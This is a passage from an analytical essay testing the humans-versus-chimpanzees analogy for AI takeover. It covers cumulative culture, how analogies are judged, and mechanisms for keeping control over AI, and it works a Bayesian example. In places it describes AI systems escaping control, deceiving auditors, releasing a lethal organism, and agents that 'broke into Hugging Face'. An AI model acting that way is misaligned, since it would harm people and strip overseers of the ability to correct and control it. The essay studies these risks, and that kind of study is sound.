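His chess example has the same problem. Chess ratings measure players' strength. An early beginner is rated about 300, and the highest rating a human has ever reached is 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that the best possible machine would be rated around 3,600. The best human is therefore much closer to perfect play than to a beginner, so he doubts that human abilities occupy only a tiny part of the possible range. But by his own figures, a player 700 points behind wins only about 1.5% of the time, so the best human would still lose nearly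 every game against that machine.

Chimpanzees may not be at exactly zero either, since the Zambian chimpanzees learned a skill they had failed to invent. If humans differ from chimpanzees greatly in degree rather than in kind, another large difference in degree could matter just as much.

Vinding mainly argues against the idea that a single AI could suddenly leap ahead of the rest of the world. If human power grew through millions of people exchanging knowledge over thousands of years, a small improvement to one machine's "brain" probably wouldn't reproduce that power overnight. Humans could still lose control gradually to many machines, and Vinding says his argument is no reason for complacency about AI.

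### Culture needs the right kind of mind

Culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees can't acquire human culture even when they live among people. The apes that Herrmann and colleagues tested had grown up in close contact with human carers, yet none learned to speak fluently. A human child raised by the same carers would have learned to talk within a few years, so something about the individual human mind must make the difference.

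That difference seems to include a willingness to copy without knowing why. According to *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (2025), chimpanzees who watch someone use a tool mostly attend to what the tool does and then develop their own technique, whereas humans copy the actions in much more detail. Boyd and colleagues describe experiments in which an adult opened a puzzle box using some obviously unnecessary steps. Children copied all the unnecessary steps, while chimpanzees mostly skipped them and so opened the box more efficiently.

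The chimpanzees' approach works badly when a learner can't tell which steps matter, even though it looks more intelligent. Women in Fiji, for example, avoid certain fish during pregnancy, which reduces their risk of poisoning, but they give quite different reasons for the taboo. A woman who ignored every rule she couldn't justify would be in more danger than one who followed custom.

Franklin's men had human minds but lacked local knowledge, while sanctuary chimpanzees live among knowledgeable people but can't absorb most of what those people know. So human power seems to require both a human mind and knowledge learned from others. The analogy's premise that intelligence explains this power is much closer to the truth if "intelligence" includes language, teaching and learning from others, because skill at solving problems on one's own doesn't explain most of it.

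### Machines that share what they learn

If accumulated knowledge is the main source of human power, AI could have a large advantage. Commenters on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* point out that training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, whereas an AI might copy itself in seconds or minutes. It also wouldn't have to lose its expertise as it aged. The Polar Inuit could forget how to build a kayak if an epidemic killed their elders, but a skill stored in thousands of copies of a program would be much harder to lose.

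But copying spreads knowledge without creating any. Boyd and colleagues explain why this matters with a simple evolutionary model. Some individuals learn directly from their surroundings, while others save effort by imitating. At first the imitators do better, so they become more common. Then they increasingly copy each other, and what they copy is more likely to be out of date. Their advantage disappears, and the population ends up no better adapted than if nobody had imitated. Copying helps the population only if it also helps to produce better knowledge, for instance because learners improve what they copy or choose the most successful teachers.

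A million AI systems that instantly shared everything would likewise benefit most if some of them kept making discoveries. AI may speed up much of that work too, but some discoveries require waiting for events in the world. For example, sharing results instantly would not shorten a five-year trial of a medicine.

Today's AI also learned much of what it knows from humans, whereas early humans had to build up their knowledge almost from nothing. One commenter doubts that the code and computing power for a modern language model could have done very much in 1950, when there was no internet to train it on. Whether AI can go on to accumulate knowledge faster than humanity is a separate question.

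Even if faster sharing is only an improvement in degree, as Vinding could reply, differences in degree have been enough to give some humans control over others. European empires took over much of the world from peoples who were just as intelligent and had languages and technologies of their own. Weapons, ships, organisation and disease gave the empires their advantage.

### A second threshold and the pace of change

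Greater intelligence doesn't consistently bring dominance among other animals, so *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argues that humans dominate because they crossed some qualitative divide. A similar divide might separate humans from future AI. The paper treats this as an open question and finds no good reason to be, say, 90% confident that such a divide exists.

One commenter suggests that the next divide could be between minds that die and minds that can copy themselves indefinitely. Such suggestions are hard to assess. An observer a million years ago would probably not have guessed what language would make possible, so people's inability to describe the next threshold is only weak evidence against one, though it is not evidence for one.

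The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a reason not to expect AI to repeat the sudden rise of humans. Evolution selected apes for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to develop science and technology. That ability could therefore stay very low for millions of years, then rise quickly once changes that were useful for other reasons happened to make it possible. AI developers, by contrast, deliberately try to improve the abilities that make their systems useful.

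A car manufacturer that has never paid attention to fuel consumption might halve it by accident when redesigning its engine. A manufacturer that has been working to reduce consumption for thirty years has already found most of the easy savings, so it will probably continue to improve, but in smaller steps.

Christiano's argument is a good reason to doubt that a jump among apes shows there will be one in AI. It is less reassuring if developers improve only what they measure, because an important ability that nobody is testing for could appear suddenly. The argument is also more about how fast AI improves than how far. Steady improvement could eventually leave AI just as far ahead of humans as a sudden jump would, though people would have more time to notice and respond.

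### The version of the premise that survives

Humans have mental abilities that let them build up knowledge over generations and use it together in large groups, while chimpanzees have these abilities only to a very limited extent. This difference explains human control over chimpanzees more accurately than the claim that each human is a better problem-solver, which is too simple.

The analogy therefore holds only if AI systems are collectively much better than humanity at discovering things, preserving what they learn and acting on it. A single machine cleverer than any individual human would not be enough. Without money, laboratories or allies, it would be somewhat like one of Franklin's sailors, whose intelligence could not make up for what he lacked. A large population of machines that ran laboratories and factories and pooled their discoveries would have a relationship to humans much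 more like that of humans to chimpanzees, even if no single machine were far more intelligent than the best human scientists.

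## How far the analogy supports a prediction about AI

In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was searching compounds similar in structure to morphine for a drug against spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and eventually on people confirmed it.

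People who use the chimpanzee analogy also reason from a familiar case to an unfamiliar one. But nobody can test their conclusion until a superintelligence exists, so its credibility depends on how good the comparison is.

### What makes an analogy strong

The meperidine example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), which also describes attempts to tell good analogies from bad ones. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things share nine out of ten known properties, there is a 90% chance that they share any other. But there is no agreed way to count properties, and many of them are irrelevant. For example, a superintelligence would have no kidneys, but that doesn't affect who would be in charge.

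The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test in 1966. The features that the two cases share must be causally connected to the conclusion in the familiar case, and the unfamiliar case must not lack anything essential to that connection. Physicists once developed their theory of heat by comparing heat to a flowing fluid. That analogy fails Hesse's test because the total amount of fluid stays the same as it flows, and physicists later discovered that this isn't true of heat.

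Paul Bartha's version, from 2010, also requires a clear connection in the familiar case, though not necessarily a causal one. A difference between the two cases weakens the analogy only if it would break that connection, and some differences strengthen the conclusion. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars might have had life too. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, which made it less like Antarctica than it is now but more suitable for life.

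In the chimpanzee analogy, humans have control because they build up and use knowledge together. AI differs from humans in being able to copy what it learns, but this doesn't weaken the analogy, since it would make control easier to gain. Other differences might break the link between shared knowledge and control. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that there is no universal formula for judging analogies, so each difference has to be judged on the facts.

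### People build AI

Chimpanzees had no part in making humans, but people choose what an AI system learns from, which behaviour to reward and whether to release it. These choices can keep people in control of a system that outperforms them. For example, programmers may lose every game to their chess program, but they still decide when it runs, and it does nothing to stop them.

A superintelligence would be harder to design safely than a chess program, because it could act far beyond a chessboard. Developers also train modern AI systems instead of writing their goals line by line, and the results can surprise them, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. If each generation of AI designed the next, people could gradually lose influence over the design. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer says he thinks that an AI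 able to build a superintelligence, but not superintelligent itself, would probably know as little as people do about how the world looks to a superintelligence.

The same difference weakens optimistic versions of the analogy. The forum post *Are We Their Chimps?* argues that a superintelligence would recognise humans as its precursors, identify with them as people identify with chimpanzees, and so protect them. Its example is Jane Goodall, who spent her life speaking up for chimpanzees. Commenters reply that chimpanzees have few rights, and that most people would happily trade chimpanzees' wellbeing for other things they want. One adds that humans evolved from apes but will build superintelligence, so there is little reason to expect it to have a human psychology. Another compares humans to the gods of human religions, whom people often disobey.

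This difference is the most likely to undermine the analogy. Chimpanzees never had the chance to decide what humans would want. If developers can give a superintelligence the goals they intend, or reliably correct it later, the fate of chimpanzees is very weak evidence about the fate of humans. Having built the superintelligence won't help developers much if they can do neither.

### Foresight and rivalry

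Unlike the apes that lived alongside early humans, people can also see the change coming and respond to it. Turing warned about it in 1951, and governments can still regulate AI, delay it or insist on keeping the means to take decisions back from AI.

But foresight helps only if people agree on what they foresee and act on it. Scientists warned about global warming for decades while emissions kept rising, partly because each country hoped that others would bear the cost of cutting them. A government that expects AI to escape control may still build it if it expects a rival to build it first. Humans have a reason to lower the estimate because foresight gives them an opportunity that chimpanzees never had, but how much to lower it depends on politics.

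Competition between AI systems might also help, because people, unlike chimpanzees, could ally with one side against another. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, Hinton thinks that only AI systems that care about people will protect them from rogue AI.

Weaker countries have sometimes survived in this way. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent in the nineteenth century while Britain and France colonised its neighbours, partly because each preferred an independent Siam to one ruled by the other. It still had to give up much territory. Siam also had a government that could negotiate and land that both empires cared about. Humans would need something comparable to offer, or an AI ally that protected humans for their own sake. Otherwise, rival AI systems might settle their differences at humans' expense.

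### Whether intelligence is a single scale

"More intelligent than humans" suggests a single ranking, with chimpanzees below people and AI above them. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the writer Kevin Kelly (2017) rejects this ranking because he sees intelligence as a mixture of many abilities. He argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any human. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

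He is probably right that there is no single scale of intelligence, but the analogy doesn't need one. Squirrels' superior memory has not given them control over the forests they live in. An AI would only need to beat humans at the abilities that determine who is in control, such as making discoveries, planning, persuading and coordinating.

One of Kelly's own comparisons supports this reply. He points out that no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task, although machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut anyone. Machines still replaced most human muscle power in industry. Specialised AI systems could similarly take over most decisions even if no single system were better than humans at everything. Kelly also argued that a general-purpose mind could not outperform specialised ones, but general-purpose language models have since overtaken many specialised programs.

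His objection to what he calls "thinkism" is stronger. Thinking alone can't reveal how cells age, and even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. An AI that needed experiments would need laboratories, and as long as people owned those, they would have something to bargain with. This is a good reason to expect a slower loss of control, though it would stop applying once AI systems ran the laboratories themselves.

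### Whether the gap would be that large

Kelly also asks why the limit of intelligence couldn't be at or just above the human level. Conitzer examines a version of this idea in which AI understands every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People would be behind, but with effort and help they could still contribute usefully to decisions, unlike chimpanzees, who can't follow a debate about logging at all.

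Conitzer doubts that humans are close to the maximum, given how recently they appeared. He takes more seriously the idea that language and culture let people eventually understand anything that matters, but he isn't confident about that either. He notes that people still struggle to grasp quantum physics intuitively a century after its development. This example is less discouraging than he suggests, since engineers have used quantum physics to build lasers and transistors without that intuitive grasp.

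If the gap were smaller, the chimpanzee comparison would be misleading, but people might still be in danger. Conitzer describes an AI whose general understanding is worse than a human's in some ways but whose speed, scale or engineering skill is far greater. Such an AI might release an organism that killed everyone, even if it couldn't develop a new scientific theory or keep itself running for more than a year. The history of apes gives little reason to expect this kind of danger.

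### When the less capable party keeps its influence

A single clear case of a much less capable party keeping control would show that a capability gap doesn't always determine who has control. Hinton believes that a mother controlled by her baby is such a case. At a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, he called it "the only model we have" of a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts", and he expects that most such systems would choose to keep them because they wouldn't want people to die.

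A baby influences its mother but can't overrule her, and Hinton seems to accept that people would be in the same position. TechCentral.ie reports that he prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because people can dismiss an assistant, whereas "you can't fire your mother". BetaKit reports that one of his slides describes AI that wants people to realise their "full but rather limited potential". In Bales's terms, humans would be disenfranchised but well cared for. Babies grow up and take over their own decisions, which people in Hinton's scenario might never do.

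A baby's influence over its mother depends on her urge to respond. Hinton has said he doesn't know how to give AI a similar motive, according to Entrepreneur. Evolution took millions of years to produce maternal care, and some mothers still neglect their children.

The chimpanzee analogy may not be the only model. *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite, appears to make infected rats less afraid of cats, in which it reproduces. It has no intelligence, but it has direct access to the rat's brain. Developers have similar access to an AI system because they can inspect and alter its internal workings. Chimpanzees have never had that kind of access to humans. Developers' access would help people only if the developers understood what they were changing and the system couldn't stop them.

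Company owners also control people who know far more than they do. Shareholders in a drug company may not be able to read its research, but they can replace its managers. The law gives them that power, and courts and police enforce it. Auditors check the accounts, and other managers are available to take over. Controlling a superintelligence this way would require auditors who could detect its deception, replacements that wouldn't side with it, and an enforcer it couldn't defeat. Other AI systems could fill some of these roles if people could trust them.

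Voters likewise know less than the officials who govern them, but they keep their influence through regular elections, a free press, and soldiers and civil servants who refuse to serve a government that ignores election results. Developers could copy elections by giving an AI system a fixed term, after which it would lose its authority unless people renewed it. The check provided by people refusing to serve is harder to copy, because a superintelligence with its own machines might not need anyone's cooperation.

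In both cases the gap is mainly in knowledge, not intelligence, and a manager who refused to leave would face thousands of equally capable people. These cases show that institutions can control experts, but they are weak evidence that institutions could control something that surpassed everyone. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the objection that corporations are also more competent than individuals but have not taken control of the future. This objection has the same limitation, because corporations are made of people and governments can set one corporation against another.

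### What keeping control would be worth

Conitzer reverses the usual ant comparison by imagining that ants had made humans loyal to them, and that the humans did what ants would want by the ants' own standards. He assumes that this works technically and uses invented memoirs by the humans to ask whether the ants would benefit.

In one memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears, but they never study the world, so when a disease strikes, they don't know what to do and the colonies collapse. In another, humans enjoy killing anteaters, so they breed them in vast farms and release them next to the colonies. The ants can't object because they can't understand what an anteater farm is.

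Restricting the humans prevents the farms but also rules out much of what humans could do. Humans who may only give information can tell ants where food is, but they can't explain an infection. If they may take only actions that ants recognise, they can steer an infected ant away from its colony but can't use an antifungal drug. In Conitzer's scenario without these limits, a council of humans debates what ants would want if they understood physics, and sends some ants travelling at close to the speed of light.

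If humans take only actions that the ants can understand, the ants are safest from misguided help but lose most of the benefits. They gain much more when humans act on theories that ants can't follow, but then humans are really making the decisions. People who insisted on approving everything a superintelligence did might face the same choice. They could refuse a cure because they didn't understand it, or accept it on trust and approve later actions on trust too.

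The story exaggerates the problem if people could understand a simplified explanation, as patients do before surgery. A patient who knows little about anaesthetics can still compare the risks and refuse the operation. Ants can't do that, and Conitzer acknowledges that his argument depends on a gap as large as the one between ants and people. A veto would also be worth keeping even if people sometimes used it badly, because it would protect them from an AI that was wrong about what they wanted. But the story shows that keeping the final say could have serious drawbacks, which polls about human control rarely cover.

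### How much one case can raise a probability

Probability theory can show how far the chimpanzee example should change someone's mind. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that, before considering any animals, Maria gives a 20% probability to the rule that *a large capability gap by itself decides who is in control*. She then considers that humans control the fate of chimpanzees.

This fact is certain if the rule is true, but humans might have gained control even if the rule is false, through numbers, weapons or luck. Suppose Maria thinks they had a two-thirds chance of doing so if the rule is false. The fact is then 1.5 times as likely if the rule is true (1 ÷ ⅔). A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying these odds by 1.5 gives 0.375, a probability of about 27% (0.375 ÷ 1.375).

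If she thinks humans would have had only a one-in-five chance of gaining control without the rule, then human control is five times as likely if the rule is true as if it is false. Her odds rise to 1.25, a probability of about 56%. The strength of the analogy as evidence therefore depends on how well other explanations account for human control. If "capability" means individual intelligence, the importance of cumulative culture makes the lower final probability more reasonable. If it includes everything that people can do together, the higher one is easier to defend, but the rule then comes close to being true by definition.

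Humans also control the fate of gorillas and orangutans, but these cases add little to the evidence from chimpanzees. The same species gained power over all three apes, with the same abilities and during the same stretch of history, so someone who knew what had happened to chimpanzees could have predicted the rest fairly well. If Maria treated the three apes as independent cases, each 1.5 times likelier under the rule, she would multiply the odds by 1.5 three times and reach about 46%, which is too high. Orangutans do add slightly to the evidence because they live in Asia, which shows that the result didn't depend on conditions in Africa. An independent case would need a different species that had surpassed its neighbours as humans did, and there isn't one on Earth.

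Arguments about AI overlap in the same way. A commenter on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* warns against asking how much each argument multiplies the odds, because the arguments aren't independent.

Maria should also include cases that count against the rule, because using only the chimpanzees would mean choosing evidence to suit the conclusion. For example, humans are far more capable than ants but have little control over what happens to ants as a whole. If she thinks that is half as likely if the rule is true as if it is false, her 27% falls to about 16%, below where she started.

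The rule is also only one way in which humans could lose the final say. Suppose Maria thinks that even if the rule is false, there is a 30% chance that they would lose it to a superintelligence for other reasons, such as gradual dependence. Her overall estimate, assuming that superintelligence exists and the gap is large, is then:

P(rule) + P(no rule) × 0.3

| What Maria takes into account | The rule is true | Humans lose the final say |
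|---|---|---|
| No animals | 20% | 44% |
| Chimpanzees, as weak evidence (1.5 times likelier) | 27% | 49% |
| Chimpanzees, as strong evidence (5 times likelier) | 56% | 69% |
| Three apes, wrongly counted as separate weak evidence | 46% | 62% |

The analogy adds only five percentage points to her estimate if it is treated as weak evidence. Most of the estimate comes from her starting point and the 30%, neither of which depends on the analogy.

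She must also avoid counting the evidence twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an analogy usually consists of facts people already know, and known facts can't raise a probability that already reflects them. AI researchers who gave a 5% chance of disaster certainly knew about chimpanzees already, so reminding them should change their answers only if they hadn't thought about what the comparison implied.

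### Arguing from analogies and illustrating with them

The researcher Matthew Barnett thinks people should largely stop relying on analogies in debates about AI risk. *Analogy bank for AI safety* recommends his essay on how analogies mislead people who mistake them for the main support for an argument. Barnett's main complaint is that people choose analogies for the picture they evoke. Someone who compares training AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may attack its owner when it grows up, could equally have chosen a golden retriever, because nothing about AI makes the chimpanzee the more natural choice.

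Hinton's comparisons give no reason to put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20% rather than 2% or 60%. In April 2025, he likened humanity to the owner of a "really cute tiger cub", according to *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025). He put the chance of a takeover at 10% to 20% and called it a "wild guess". The tiger cub illustrates the danger, and the mother he spoke about four months later illustrates a possible solution, so the two comparisons are compatible.

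Analogies can also add assumptions that nobody has defended. The psychologist Dedre Gentner explains in *Analogy* (2025) that when people match two cases, they carry over other features of the familiar case as possible conclusions about the other. These conclusions may be wrong and need checking. Someone who pictures humans as chimpanzees may also picture AI as a rival species with a drive to expand, although the comparison of abilities doesn't include such a drive.

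Barnett accepts that analogies can explain an idea or show that something is logically possible. To estimate a probability, he wants people to look for all the relevant cases, including those that count against their view, or to argue directly about how AI works. He expects AI systems to learn from human data, fill human roles and face constant inspection, which would make them unlike wild animals. But this expectation is based on today's systems, which, like apes, may be a poor guide to a superintelligence.

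Matthijs Maas is more tolerant of analogies. His Institute for Law & AI review, *AI is Like…*, lists 55 ways of describing AI, including as a brain, an alien, a tool, an animal, a weapon and humanity's successor. Each draws attention to different problems. Calling AI a product suggests product safety rules, for example, while calling it a weapon suggests arms control. Maas recommends asking what a metaphor emphasises, what it hides, and which others would have fitted the same features, rather than looking for the correct one.

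The chimpanzee analogy emphasises the gap in ability and the helplessness of the weaker side. It leaves out that people build AI, train it on human writing and can still decide whether to keep building it. The metaphor of AI as humanity's "mind children", also on Maas's list, emphasises people's role in making AI but makes it easy to forget that AI might be far more capable than they are.

Defenders of the chimpanzee analogy can reply that it only has to show that losing control is possible. One example is enough for that, and the differences between the chimpanzee and AI cases matter much less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction between showing that an idea deserves investigation and showing how probable it is. The chimpanzee analogy easily meets the lower standard. It is a counterexample to the claims that one kind of mind could never take control of another's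 fate, or that it would have to feel hostile to do so.

But many people use the analogy to claim more. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* includes a "second species argument", whose premise is that humans dominate other animals and whose conclusion is that humans "will lose control over the future" if a cognitively superior "species" appears. Musk similarly used the chimpanzee comparison to predict that humans would probably not be in charge in ten years. Both claims go beyond what is possible, so they can't be defended by saying that an analogy only shows what is possible.

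### Whether analogies change people's estimates

No published experiment seems to have tested whether hearing the chimpanzee analogy changes how likely people think humans are to lose control to AI. Kestin and Soares note that little research has examined how audiences revise their views after hearing structured arguments about the danger. Their own Harvard audience heard a full argument about the risk of extinction, so its change of opinion can't show what any single comparison contributed.

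Research on other subjects suggests that metaphors have a modest effect. Maas cites a 2011 study in which some participants read a description of crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". The "beast" group was more likely to recommend tougher law enforcement, but most of the "virus" group recommended it too.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment about AI, in which 815 Americans read articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Some versions used human-like descriptions of how the systems "think" and make decisions, while others described the mechanisms behind them. Participants answered questions before and after reading, including whether humans might become unable to turn off advanced AI. With the results for both technologies combined, the wording made little or no difference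 to views on losing control.

Another 97 participants read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. They came away with a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Their answers about losing control were inconclusive, so even direct warnings didn't clearly change the opinion that the chimpanzee analogy is supposed to change. But this group was small, and everyone took part in only one session. Hou and colleagues point out that people might respond differently to language they encounter repeatedly over months or years, as many have with the comparison to apes.

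Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested arguments about AI risk more directly in a survey of Americans. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Grace calls the survey "small and scrappy" and says the first results were so confusing that they ran four versions. A better experiment would give one group the chimpanzee analogy, another a comparison with golden retrievers, and a third the same argument without any animals, and ask all three how likely humans are to keep the final say.
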